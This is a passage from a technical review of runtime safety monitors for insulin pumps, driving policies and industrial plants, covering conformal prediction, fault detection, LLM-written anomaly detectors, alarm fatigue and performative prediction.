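Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16, forecasting whether it would drop below a minimum altitude in the next two seconds. The prediction error stayed within the 95% margin in 96 of 100 test flights, and no flight classified as safe dropped below the minimum. For a simulated car steered by a network that imitates an expert, the error stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 drives, and one drive classified as safe broke the car's safety rule. These figures show that "safe" verdicts were reliable, but they don't show how many alarms were unnecessary.

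A second version puts a margin around every forecast state and takes the worst case. It can show which part of a rule is in danger, but it divides δ by the number of time steps. With 200 steps and δ = 0.05, the minimum number of cases rises from 19 to 3,999. There were 5,680 cases for the aircraft but only 200 for the car, so the car tests used only the simpler version.

In either version, the forecast has to reach far enough ahead for someone to act, but longer forecasts have larger errors, which widen the margin and produce more alarms.

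### When people react to the warning

A warning alone can break exchangeability. Suppose engineers collect forecast errors before they switch on the alarm. Later the monitor predicts a low of 60 mg/dL, the user hears the alarm and eats some sugar, and glucose never drops below 95. The predicted ρ was −10 and the actual one was 25, so R is −35. In the data, the successful warning looks like a much too pessimistic forecast. If the program recalibrates on many such cases, C shrinks and the monitor warns less often. Conversely, a user who relies on the alarm may stop checking the screen and skip the snack that used to prevent a low, so the old margin becomes too small.

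*Weighted* conformal prediction can correct for an input shift. If 20% of the calibration meals were at night but a new job raises the share to 60%, each night-time error counts three times and each daytime error counts half. This restores coverage if the weights are right and a given meal and dose still have the same effect. Weighting cannot correct for a relation shift, such as one caused by steroids, or for a shift in something the system does not record.

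*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that allows for any kind of shift up to a stated size. Its first example is a robot arm that completes its task beside a person but fails after the person's behaviour and the position of a package change. One measure of the shift, ε, is the largest change in the probability of any event. To keep 95% coverage when ε is at most 0.03, the monitor needs a margin that would cover 98% of errors from before the shift, and calculating that margin takes at least 49 cases. If ε reaches 0.05, the margin becomes infinite.

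That limit allows only a small shift. In the robot experiment, the starting position of a box varies within a 20 cm square, and the test moves the square by 1 cm along each axis. The old and new squares overlap by 90%, so the distributions of starting positions alone differ by almost 0.10. The guarantee holds only if the forecast errors shift less than the positions do, which is possible. For human behaviour, someone would also have to know ε in advance.

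*Adaptive* conformal prediction drops the limit and learns from its misses. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use the rule

new δ = old δ + 0.005 × (0.1 − e)

where e is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers δ by 0.0045, which widens the margin. A success raises it by 0.0005. It takes nine successes to cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10%, whatever people do.

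The guarantee covers only the average miss rate, which after T steps is within about 181 ÷ T of the target. Getting within 5 percentage points therefore takes some 3,600 steps, or almost 13 days of glucose readings. Even then, a 10% miss rate allows 29 misses a day, and all of them could fall in the two and a half hours after dinner. The rule is also slow in an emergency. If δ starts at 10%, it would reach zero and force an alarm only after 23 misses in a row, or nearly two hours of readings.

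### Tests on learned driving policies

Lin and colleagues tested the adaptive method on two simulated cars whose steering policies were learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The first, a small racing car, drove through a corridor using 21 lidar beams. The second drove on a two-lane track and had trained with one other car. The monitor forecast five time steps ahead and raised an alarm if it predicted that the car would get too close to a wall or another vehicle.

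The program also uses *incremental learning*. It saves cases where the forecast was badly wrong, trains an additional forecaster on them, and then picks whichever forecaster best matches the current situation. The table gives results for two of the hardest tests.

| Test | Method | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct | Average warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar beams missing | Forecast with no margin | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
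| | Ordinary conformal margin | 56% | 85% | 3.1 |
| | Adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | Adaptive margin and incremental learning | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Up to five other cars | Forecast with no margin | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
| | Ordinary conformal margin | 90% | 67% | 4.5 |
| | Adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | Adaptive margin and incremental learning | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

On the crowded track, the adaptive margin caught more violations than the ordinary margin, but almost half its alarms were false. With missing beams, it caught no more than the ordinary margin, and the large improvement came from retraining the forecaster on recordings that included crashes, which are easy to produce in a simulator. The method of Zhao and colleagues did worse than the ordinary margin in both tests, predicting 45% and 77% of violations, because the shifts were larger than the method allows for.

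The warnings came almost as early as a five-step forecast allowed. Whether that is early enough depends on who or what has to respond. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, five steps could be long enough to trigger automatic braking but too short for a driver to take over.

The tests were also easier than real driving in that Lin and colleagues assume the monitor knows the exact position of the car and every obstacle. The missing beams therefore impaired the steering but not the monitor. In an insulin pump, the monitor would usually rely on the same glucose sensor as the controller.

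Other recent monitors combine forecasts with tests for unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews several. ODDIT, made for autonomous ships, predicts the ship's next state with a simulated copy of the ship, then uses an autoencoder to test whether that state would be unfamiliar. AESOP compares a robot's situation with its earlier experience and uses a large language model to help choose a fallback.

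### Harmless shifts and familiar dangers

Many unfamiliar inputs do no harm. Lin and colleagues tested a small network on a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. For many settings, the cart's movements became very unlikely given the training data, while the robustness value stayed high. An alarm for unfamiliar data would have gone off although the pole was in no danger of falling. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes its input unfamiliar but is irrelevant to the task.

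Such alarms have drawbacks. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) criticises systems that decline to act whenever they detect a shift, which helps only if somebody else can take over. It also cites research on medical monitors, where needless alarms tire out staff and put patients at risk. In an AID system, a detector trained on the user's usual days might raise an alarm for every night-time meal after the user changes jobs, even if each dose was right.

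There is a strong case for forecasting violations instead when the requirement is easy to state and the forecaster still works under the new conditions. But Lin and colleagues' forecaster missed about half the violations when beams were missing, until they retrained it. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can be a useful check on the forecaster. An alarm from it would mean that the forecast deserves less trust, not that harm is coming.

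Neither kind of monitor is reliable when a dangerous situation resembles an ordinary one. Two objects can differ in meaning but share the texture and shape that a network responds to, and Hodge and colleagues describe such cases as an open problem. A policy can also fail on familiar inputs. If a network has not learned a traffic sign that appears in its training images, a detector that compares new images with those images would be unlikely to flag the sign. Hodge and colleagues therefore warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. They add that few papers report their detectors' running times, and fewer report the worst case.

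The delayed insulin dose from the earlier example could get past all these monitors. Glucose of 270 mg/dL after a large meal, followed by a 3-unit correction, is common in the log, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs would not flag it. A drift test needs many days, but the danger develops within hours. A forecaster can use only the logged doses, and the log records all 7.5 units of the meal bolus as delivered on time. If the blockage clears two and a half hours later, the forecaster treats about 71% of the 4.5 held-back units as already used up, although none of them has acted yet. It therefore leaves out 3.2 units, enough to lower glucose by a further 160 mg/dL. A margin based on ordinary forecast errors would not cover an error this large. To detect the problem, a monitor would have to use a physical model to estimate how strongly the body is responding to each logged dose.

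## Can a monitor find a fault while every reading is still safe?

A blocked insulin dose changes how glucose responds to the pump before it makes glucose dangerously low. In the earlier example, a blockage held back 4.5 of the 7.5 units for a 75 g meal. Until those units reached the body, glucose was high, well above 70 mg/dL, so a low-glucose alarm would not have sounded. But glucose was also higher than it should have been after the logged dose. A monitor can use that difference to detect the blockage if it can work out how high glucose should be.

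### Comparing readings with a model

Engineers have long detected faults by running a model of the plant alongside the real one. The *residual* is the measured value minus the model's prediction. It stays close to zero in a healthy system, and a fault shifts it.

For the blocked dose, suppose again that food acts fastest after 40 minutes and insulin after 60. The model predicts glucose from the logged 7.5 units, but only 3 units act. The table compares the resulting residual with the residual for a user whose pump works but who ate 26 g more carbohydrate than they entered.

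| Minutes after the meal | Residual with blocked dose (mg/dL) | Residual with 26 g uncounted (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 7 |
| 30 | 20 | 23 |
| 50 | 46 | 46 |
| 60 | 59 | 57 |
| 120 | 134 | 104 |

If ordinary residuals have a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off after about 50 minutes, when the screen shows 223 mg/dL instead of the predicted 177. On these curves, glucose reaches 270, the reading that prompted the dangerous correction, about 20 minutes after the alarm, so the warning would come in time.

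However, the two residuals are almost the same for the first hour, and 26 g was people's average error for medium-sized meals in the comparison with a phone app. The alarm would show that something is wrong but not whether the pump or the meal entry is at fault. This matters because a correction bolus is the right response to a miscounted meal but the wrong one to a delayed dose.

The same difficulty arises with sensors. *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, by Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues, considers an attacker who adds a false offset to the glucose readings. The method uses a *Kalman filter*, which corrects the model's prediction after every reading and gives more weight to the prediction or the reading, whichever is more reliable. A χ² (chi-squared) test then compares the squared residual with its normal variance. For the residual of 45 mg/dL, the ratio is 45²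 ÷ 15² = 9. The paper names large unknown disturbances, such as meals, as a key challenge because they also produce large residuals.

Some detectors learn what normal data look like and need no labelled examples of faults, so they are most useful for faults that nobody has seen before. Meneghetti, Susto and Del Favero (2019) applied this approach to pump faults in simulated data in *Detection of Insulin Pump Malfunctioning to Improve Safety in Artificial Pancreas*.

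### Known and unknown faults

Maity and colleagues (2023) arrange faults in what they call an error lattice. The first word of each label refers to the particular system and the second to the whole field.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known–known | The system has protection that works, and the field knows about it | Glucose sensor errors |
| Known–unknown | Protection exists but often fails, here and in other products | Forecasts of low glucose; object detection in cars |
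| Unknown–known | The field knows a remedy that this system lacks | The missing protection in the 737 MAX |
| Unknown–unknown | Nobody tested the system for the fault or had seen it in the field | The MiniMed cartridge fault before the first cases |

The labels are a little confusing, because everyone in the field knows that forecasts of low glucose can fail. The field lacks a dependable remedy. Faults can also change class when a maker adapts a remedy from elsewhere to its own product, or when other makers adopt one that works. The cartridge fault stopped being an unknown unknown once Medtronic and the FDA described it.

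Maity and colleagues hypothesize that an unknown fault in the last class breaks the physical relation between the system's inputs and outputs, even when the output looks normal. In the terms used earlier, this is a relation shift. To catch such a fault, they therefore monitor the coefficients of the equations that describe the body rather than the glucose readings.

### Relearning the body's equations

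The method starts from a simplified form of the *Bergman minimal model*, a standard description of how insulin lowers glucose. In the original model, the effect of insulin is multiplied by current glucose. The simplified version multiplies it by a constant instead, which makes the equations linear:

dI/dt = −n·I + p₄·u₁

dA/dt = −p₁·A + p₂·(I − I_b)

dG/dt = −G_b·A − p₃·G + u₂/V

I is insulin in the blood, A is insulin in the tissue fluid and G is glucose, each expressed as a change from its starting level. The inputs are insulin from the pump (u₁) and glucose from food (u₂), and I_b is the background insulin level. The other letters are coefficients. Only glucose has a sensor, so the method has to infer I and A.

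Maity and colleagues turn these equations into a small *recurrent neural network*, whose output at one moment feeds into its calculation for the next. Each variable gets one node. Two nodes are linked only if the corresponding term appears in the equations, so the glucose node receives a signal from insulin in the tissue but none directly from insulin in the blood. The weights on the links are the equations' coefficients. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them until the network reproduces the recorded glucose curve.

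Once the system is in use, the program repeats this training on new data. It then finds the coefficient that has changed most, as a fraction of its reference value, and raises an alarm if that change falls outside the range seen in healthy data.

There are two mathematical difficulties with the coefficients. The proof that the network follows the equations requires a short time step τ. For an error factor Ψ, the condition is

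τ ≤ √(2Ψ) ÷ n

With the simulator's n of 0.1406 per minute, an error factor of 5% requires a step of at most 2.2 minutes. At a glucose sensor's usual five-minute step, the guaranteed error factor rises to about 25%. The preprint assumes the condition holds.

Glucose readings also cannot determine every coefficient. If p₂ doubles and G_b halves, the calculated insulin in the tissue doubles, but its effect on glucose stays the same. The network could therefore fit the same glucose curve with different values of p₂ and G_b. Maity and colleagues argue that training has a single solution, but their argument requires nonnegative weights, and their table gives G_b as −80. The coefficients still came out within 10% of the simulator's settings in the healthy runs, perhaps because of the starting weights or some other detail of the training.

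### Thirty out of thirty-one faults

The 2024 preprint by Maity and colleagues tests the method on three simulated systems. In the insulin system, the faults are the blockages described earlier, half of them combined with a phantom meal. In the aircraft, the angle-of-attack reading is wrong by 0.2 to 0.9 radians (11 to 52 degrees) while an automatic controller adjusts the pitch. In the car, a programmer has given a variable in the braking software too few bits. A weight of 10,000 is then stored as 16, the remainder after dividing by 256, so the car brakes less firmly.

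| Simulated fault | Faults detected | Healthy range of the score | Score in faulty runs | Detected by output-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin blockage | 10 of 10 | −0.022 to 0.038 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0 of 10 |
| Aircraft sensor error | 9 of 10 | 0.030 to 0.112 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0 of 10 |
| Braking software error | 11 of 11 | Not given | −17.4 on average | Not given |

The insulin scores are the most impressive. Even the lowest is seven times the upper limit, so moderate changes to the limit would not have affected the result. The aircraft scores are much closer to the limit, and raising it from 0.112 to 0.14 would have left three of the ten errors undetected instead of one. The simulated aircraft uses a textbook controller that moves the elevator, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser, so the experiment is only a rough stand-in for the 737 MAX.

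The output-based method belongs to the same line of work as *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020), which fits a model to a system's simulated runs and puts a conformal band around the model's predictions. Maity and colleagues rebuilt such a method and used it to check whether the output's robustness value had left its usual range. But according to their 2023 paper, glucose stayed above 70 mg/dL in all the insulin runs, so a method that monitors the safety margin is unlikely to detect the faults. A classical residual test would have been a fairer baseline because it compares glucose with what the model predicts for the logged dose, but neither version of the paper includes one.

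Maity and colleagues call the detection rate "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of alarms that are correct. That share depends on the number of false alarms, but the preprint includes no fresh healthy runs in which a false alarm could occur, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have scored 31 out of 31.

### Six healthy cases

The insulin range comes from 12 healthy simulations, six for the reference and six for calibration. For each calibration case, Maity and colleagues calculate how much further its most-changed coefficient lies from the simulator's setting than the reference does. The six results, in order, are

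−0.0168, 0.0011, 0.0028, 0.0048, 0.0225, 0.0328

They aim for 95% coverage and choose a position in this list by rounding up (n/2 + 1) × 0.95. With n = 6, this gives position 4 and a margin of 0.0048. But the formula halves n because n is meant to be the number of cases before the split, which is 12. The correct calculation is (12/2 + 1) × 0.95 = 6.65, which rounds up to position 7. The list has only six entries, so the margin should be infinite, as with the forecasting monitors in the previous section.

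The published range of −0.0216 to 0.0376 is also wider than the method describes. It matches the range of the six healthy results extended by 0.0048 at each end, so all six necessarily fall inside it. If a new healthy case is exchangeable with those six, it has a 1 in 7 chance of exceeding the highest of them. The extra 0.0048 makes a false alarm less likely, but estimating by how much requires assuming a distribution.

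Coverage is also only an average over possible calibration sets. If the limit is the highest of six results, about one calibration set in eight would give a limit that covers less than 70% of future healthy cases. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) addresses guarantees for small samples like this. Running more healthy simulations would be an easy fix here, because 19 calibration cases are enough for 95% coverage.

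### When a healthy body looks faulty

A harder problem is that the simulator's coefficients stay the same in all 12 healthy simulations. The simulations differ in insulin and food, with boluses of 5 to 32 units and meals of 6 to 27 g. The range therefore reflects errors in estimating a body that never changes, and more simulations of the same body would not solve this.

Judging from the six results, the alarm goes off when a coefficient is about 10% away from the simulator's setting. Women in the interviews described earlier reported needing up to 35% more insulin during part of their cycle. In the invented exercise example, one unit of insulin covered 15 g of carbohydrate instead of 10, a change of 50%. Either change could trigger an alarm when nothing is wrong with the pump. If the range allowed for a 50% change in any coefficient, the monitor would still detect only two or three of the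 ten simulated blockages.

The direction of the change could help separate the causes, since exercise makes insulin look stronger and a blockage at first makes it look weaker. The score loses this information because it keeps only the size of the largest change. Steroids and one phase of the menstrual cycle also make insulin look weaker, so direction would not distinguish them from a blockage. The speed of the change might, since the cycle's effect develops over days and a blockage can appear within an hour.

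False meal entries can change the coefficients too. If u₂ includes food that nobody ate, the network has to change something else to match the glucose curve. The preprint tests false meal entries only together with a blockage, so the five alarms in those runs could be partly or entirely due to the false entries.

The coefficients also don't identify the fault clearly. The score was 0.37 with 20% of the dose blocked and 0.36 with 80% blocked, although the blockages also lasted for different times. The 2023 and 2024 papers label the columns of coefficients differently, so it is risky to draw conclusions about the body from any one column. The method is better suited to detecting that the equations no longer fit than to identifying the cause.

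Maity and colleagues illustrate the difference in detection delay with an artificial signal that has an error at time 20. The output-based method detects the error at 30.1, and they say their own method detects it as soon as it occurs. They give no delay in minutes for the insulin blockages, where detection cannot be immediate. Fifteen minutes after the blocked dose in the first table, glucose is only 6 mg/dL higher than predicted, which is well within ordinary sensor error. A program that fits several coefficients to readings taken every five minutes also needs time to collect enough readings after the fault.

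### Harder tests for the same idea

The group has since published a journal version, *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Safety Critical Systems*, and a successor to the method, SPIE-AD. In *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, which presents SPIE-AD, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) define an unknown unknown more narrowly, as a change in the system's dynamics that does not alter the distribution of the data. They built eight benchmarks of such faults and report that SPIE-AD beat existing detectors on all eight and on six other real-world datasets.

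They also criticise how researchers score detectors. The usual measures are *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall*, the share of faulty moments that the detector flags. The *F1 score* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Many studies apply *point adjustment*, which counts a whole fault as detected if the alarm goes off at any moment during it. Suppose a fault lasts 100 time steps, and a detector flags one of them and 10 healthy steps. Its precision is 1/11, or 9%, and its recall is 1%. Point adjustment raises the precision to 91% and the recall to 100%. Other studies choose the alarm threshold using the test data. Banerjee and Gupta show that even untrained methods can match or beat the established ones when both practices are used. The established methods do much worse on the new benchmarks without these practices.

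This correction is useful, and it also applies to claims about early warning, because point adjustment gives a late alarm full credit. But the narrow definition favours a method based on dynamics. A real blockage that sends glucose above 300 mg/dL may also change the distribution of readings, and simpler detectors might then find it.

Results from real faults would be more convincing. Papernotes' secondary summary, *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, gives SPIE-AD an F1 score of 70 on data from a real blockage in a Medtronic system and 91.5 on simulated cartridge faults. If those figures are accurate, the method loses much of its advantage outside the simulator. Independent replication would also help, because Arizona State University has a commercial interest. Skysong Innovations' *Framework for Early Detection of Unknown-Unknowns* advertises the original approach to potential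 licensees.

Hilmi, Vatn and colleagues also relearn equations during use, for process systems that wear out. In those systems, a slow change in the coefficients is what an operator wants to know about, whereas in a person it may just reflect the menstrual cycle.

### Could a monitor rule out a missed meal?

If a monitor could detect an unannounced meal, it would be more likely to detect a blockage. Ngabonziza and colleagues tried to detect missed announcements in data from a trial in which people ate snacks without a bolus. Twelve people completed the trial, but only five had enough usable snack data. Those five ate 55 snacks in total.

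For each snack, the researchers took the glucose and insulin data from 30 minutes before to two hours after. They calculated how glucose and insulin were related across this window and turned the table of numbers into a greyscale image. They made a second set of images, representing "no meal", from the period between two and four and a half hours after the same snack. They then trained a small image-recognition network for each person to tell the two kinds apart.

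Accuracy ranged from 60% to 69%, and F1 scores from 0.58 to 0.65. Guessing would give 50%, because there were the same number of images of each kind. A vision transformer, a larger type of image network, did no better for any of the five and scored 45% for one of them.

Even these modest figures may be too high. The 55 snacks produced 1,555 meal images, or about 28 per snack, and the researchers set aside 30% of the images for testing. They do not say whether they kept each snack's images together. If they split the images at random, almost every snack would have some in training and some in testing, so the network could score well partly by recognising images from the same afternoon. Khan, Al Farid and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Early-warning industrial fault detection based on physics-guided residual learning and calibrated CRNNs* by assigning each run of a simulated chemical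 plant entirely to training or testing. Their detector, which learns from residuals, reached about 99% accuracy, but on a standard benchmark that involves no human body.

The snack detector would also be late, because it needs data up to two hours after the snack. By then, 80% of the food's effect has appeared, according to the curve used above. The detector would also raise many false alarms. Suppose it is right 64% of the time for both kinds of image, and a day has eight such windows, one of them with an unannounced snack. On average, it would detect 0.64 snacks a day and raise 7 × 0.36 = 2.5 false alarms, so only one alarm in five would be correct.

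Faster detectors may be possible. *Online Meal Detection Based on CGM Data Dynamics* (2025) describes a method that uses features of how glucose changes over time, and claims that it detects meals more accurately and with less delay than traditional approaches. But a detector meant to tell a meal from a blockage would also have to be tested on blockages, since both raise glucose.

### Letting a language model write the checks

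An expert on the plant normally has to write its equations. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, use a large language model to write them instead. Their plant is a water network with tanks, pumps and a valve, and the faults are attacks. The attacker hides many of these attacks by replaying old readings or shifting them slightly.

The model uses a description of the plant and a year of normal data to propose physical relations, such as that a pump has no flow when it is off, or that the change in a tank's level must match the water going in and out. For example, a tank with a floor area of 100 m² that receives 30 m³ and loses 20 m³ in an hour should rise by 0.1 m. If an attacker replays an old reading that shows no change, the level looks normal, but the residual (the measured change minus the expected change) is −0.1 m.

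The program fits the unknown constants, such as the floor area, on one part of the normal data and tests the relation on another. It reports how often the relation would cause a false alarm and whether it would react to a reading shifted by half a standard deviation. The language model uses these results to revise its proposals, submits between 4 and 24 of them, and has no further role. The finished detector is a fixed list of formulas that an engineer can read, and an alarm points to the part of the plant whose relation has failed.

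With Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.878 on seven test attacks, against 0.504 for the best of six statistical and neural-network detectors. Precision was about the same (0.885 against 0.904), but recall was much higher (0.874 against 0.349). The other detectors usually detected the start of an attack but missed the rest once the attacker began to hide the effects. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues count every hour separately and set the threshold on normal data, so these scores do not depend on the practices that Banerjee and Gupta criticise.

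The benchmark and its attack schedules are public, so they may have been in the language model's training data. One experiment partly answers this concern. The F1 score was still 0.858 when the plant's description was cut to a single sentence and every signal was renamed. The score fell by 0.28 when the model had the full description but could not test its ideas on data. Testing therefore mattered more than textbook knowledge. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) applies a similar approach to many kinds of time series, including some from outside engineering.

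One attack resembles the hidden insulin blockage. The attacker altered a tank's level reading on its way to the controller, while the reported level stayed normal. The new detector flagged the attack for only 19% of its duration, because most of the relations it could check still held.

The method works well when a relation hardly varies in normal operation, as with the flow through a pump that is off. The relation between insulin and glucose varies with exercise, illness and uncounted snacks, and a language model cannot write a formula that removes this variation. An extra measurement might help more. With a flow sensor between the cartridge and the skin, a monitor could compare the commanded dose with the insulin that passed through the tube, regardless of what the user had eaten. It would detect a blocked or delayed dose within minutes, but not a leak beyond the sensor.

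## What happens after the warning sounds?

A flow sensor in the tube would need a rule for when to raise an alarm, and any rule will sometimes be wrong. People who hear too many false alarms may stop responding, and then even an early warning won't help.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose a monitor checks every glucose reading and wrongly raises an alarm for 1% of the healthy ones. At 288 readings a day, that is about three false alarms a day, or 288 in 100 days. Suppose also that a real fault occurs once in 100 days and that the monitor catches 95% of real faults. The share of alarms that are real is then

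0.95 ÷ (288 + 0.95) = 0.33%

or about one in 300. The monitor rarely errs on any single reading, but there are 28,800 readings for every fault. To get down to one false alarm a month, it would have to be wrong on only one reading in 8,640.

| False alarms per reading | Time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 hours | 1 in 300 |
| 0.1% | 3.5 days | 1 in 31 |
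| 0.012% | 1 month | 1 in 4.5 |

Even in the last row, most alarms are false. Catching every fault instead of 95% of them would hardly change these figures.

A common remedy is to wait for several suspicious readings in a row. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would produce a false alarm about every 35 days, and requiring three would produce one only every nine or ten years. But errors tend to come in clusters. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* (Giza, Kotanidou and colleagues, 2025) describes how glucose in the tissue around a sensor drops when someone sleeps on it. The readings can then stay low until the person turns over. If half of all false readings are followed by another, requiring three in a row still produces a false alarm about every three days.

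Waiting for two extra readings also reduces lead time by ten minutes, during which glucose falling by 2 mg/dL per minute drops by 20 mg/dL. In the earlier example, the alarm had to sound at 134 mg/dL to protect a user who was awake. With the delay, the first suspicious reading would have to come at 154 mg/dL.

The delay is more acceptable for less urgent alarms. Giza and colleagues cite a study of hypothetical alarms, which would have gone off 22–41% more often for a tighter target range than for the usual one. Requiring three consecutive readings before an alarm offset some of the increase.

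### Alarm fatigue

People with *alarm fatigue* respond badly to alarms, or switch them off, after too many false or unnecessary ones. Giza and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of children with type 1 diabetes and their families. A few studies found no alarm fatigue, while others found it in 26–50% of participants. In one anonymous survey, about a quarter of parents and caregivers admitted they did not respond to repeated alarms. In another study, half of the people who had stopped using their glucose sensor said too many alarms were a reason.

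The studies measured fatigue in different ways, which may explain some of the spread. Several measured it by the share of people who stopped using a device, which ranged from 12% to 62%, although people also stop for other reasons. Giza and colleagues add that nobody knows how many alarms the average child's sensor produces, or whether more alarms change how people respond. A lower false-alarm rate would plausibly make people respond more often, but these studies do not show by how much.

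Clinicians disagree about where to set the low-glucose alarm. Some advise families to set it very low, so that it rarely goes off without good reason. Others prefer a higher setting, which catches more lows and gives families more time to act. People can also overreact to a warning. Some families gave so much carbohydrate after a low-glucose alert that glucose then rose too high.

Alarms can still help. *GlucOS* describes a test with six students whose glucose sensors already had ordinary low-glucose alarms. A program on their phones also fitted a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warned them if the line would cross into hypoglycaemia within 15 minutes. Over two months, average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, about 16 minutes less a day, and it fell for all six students. The test had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking part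 in a study. Fifteen minutes is also less than half the time the awake user in the earlier example needed, so such a warning will often shorten a low without preventing it.

Five of the six participants changed the alert settings, which included the threshold and how often the alert repeated. The developers had first tried to choose the settings automatically, but concluded that letting people choose made them more engaged. They also had to move the alert program because it originally depended on an internet connection, and one participant got no warnings on a canoeing trip.

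Hospitals have the same problem, according to research Lin and Lee cite. In control rooms, the problem is often a flood of alarms from a single fault. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, gave 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, three faults to handle in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They tried to predict from 87 people's logs who would fail. They used only data, such as how many alarms went off and how many displays the person opened, that a real control room could collect without eye trackers or other wearable sensors.

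The better model was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 72% for always predicting success, and it caught 78% of the failures. The number of alarms was its strongest predictor. *Reaction time*, here the time someone took to switch a control from automatic to manual, did not help. People who switched quickly were no more likely to take the right action.

The importance of the alarm count should be interpreted with some caution, because a wrong action can set off further alarms. In the hardest scenario, where a reactor could overheat, failure meant reaching a very high temperature that had its own alarm. The count is therefore partly a result of failure, and a control room would need a prediction before the failure happens.

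The share of predictions that are correct also depends on how common failures are. In the experiment, 28% of runs failed, and 84% of the model's predictions of failure were correct. If 1% of responses in a real plant went wrong, only 12% of the same model's predictions of failure would be correct. A supervisor who received these predictions could soon develop alarm fatigue as well.

There is some evidence that filtering out less critical alarms helps. In the hardest scenario, people whose system did this failed less often than people who saw every alarm. In one model of the results, the chance of success was 52% with filtering and 22% without it. Results for an AI assistant that suggested what to do were less clear. It helped people respond faster and more accurately to a moderately difficult fault. In the hardest scenario, the group with the assistant ranked last of the three groups given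 some form of support in one model, but first in another.

### What attention reminders do to drivers

Many warnings in a partly automated car remind the driver to pay attention, and they get stronger if the driver doesn't respond. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

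In one study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla for a month. They covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. On average, they responded within about three seconds. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those continued until the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver caused 12 of the lockouts.

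Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers also responded about half a second faster after the first week, but around the alerts they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things. A fast response had become a worse sign of attention, which is a relation shift in the data the car uses to monitor its driver. A company that looked only at response times and escalations might miss this shift and conclude that its reminders were working better every week.

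The other study followed 29 people who drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than without it. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. A third group, which drove after an update to the attention reminders, did not become more distracted, but its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time. The researchers could not tell whether the software or the choice of drivers explained the difference.

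The reminders reliably got drivers to respond but did not keep them attentive. IIHS notes that the effect on safety is hard to measure because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. The Tesla monitored attention only through a steering-wheel sensor, so the results may not apply to cars that track the driver's eyes with a camera.

The danger continues for a while even after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They measured *time to collision*, the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of 6 seconds.

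In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In cases where the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Taking over did not necessarily make things worse, because the gap was already closing and braking takes time to work, so some further drop was likely whoever was driving. The study does not separate out takeovers that followed a warning. Still, the result is a good reason to keep automatic collision avoidance running after the driver has taken control.

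### Warnings that remove their own evidence

A warning that prevents a low looks like a false alarm in the log. Recalibrating a forecasting monitor on such cases shrinks its margin, and retraining a monitor on them can even make it stop warning altogether.

In an invented example, a certain pattern of falling glucose leads to hypoglycaemia 60% of the time if nobody acts. The monitor warns when it estimates the risk at more than 30%. Users act on 80% of the warnings, always in time, so the log shows hypoglycaemia after only

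0.2 × 60% = 12%

of them. A program that retrains on this log learns that the pattern is fairly harmless, and the monitor no longer warns about it. The risk goes back to 60%, and the next retraining brings the warning back.

Keeping all the old data would not solve the problem. If w is the share of recorded cases that had a warning, the program estimates the risk at

60% − 48% × w

which drops to 30% when w reaches 62.5%. The monitor would keep switching on and off around that point, so more than a third of these falls would come without a warning. This is another case of performative prediction, and it punishes good warnings. If users had acted on only 40% of them, the log would have shown a risk of 36% and the monitor would have continued to warn.

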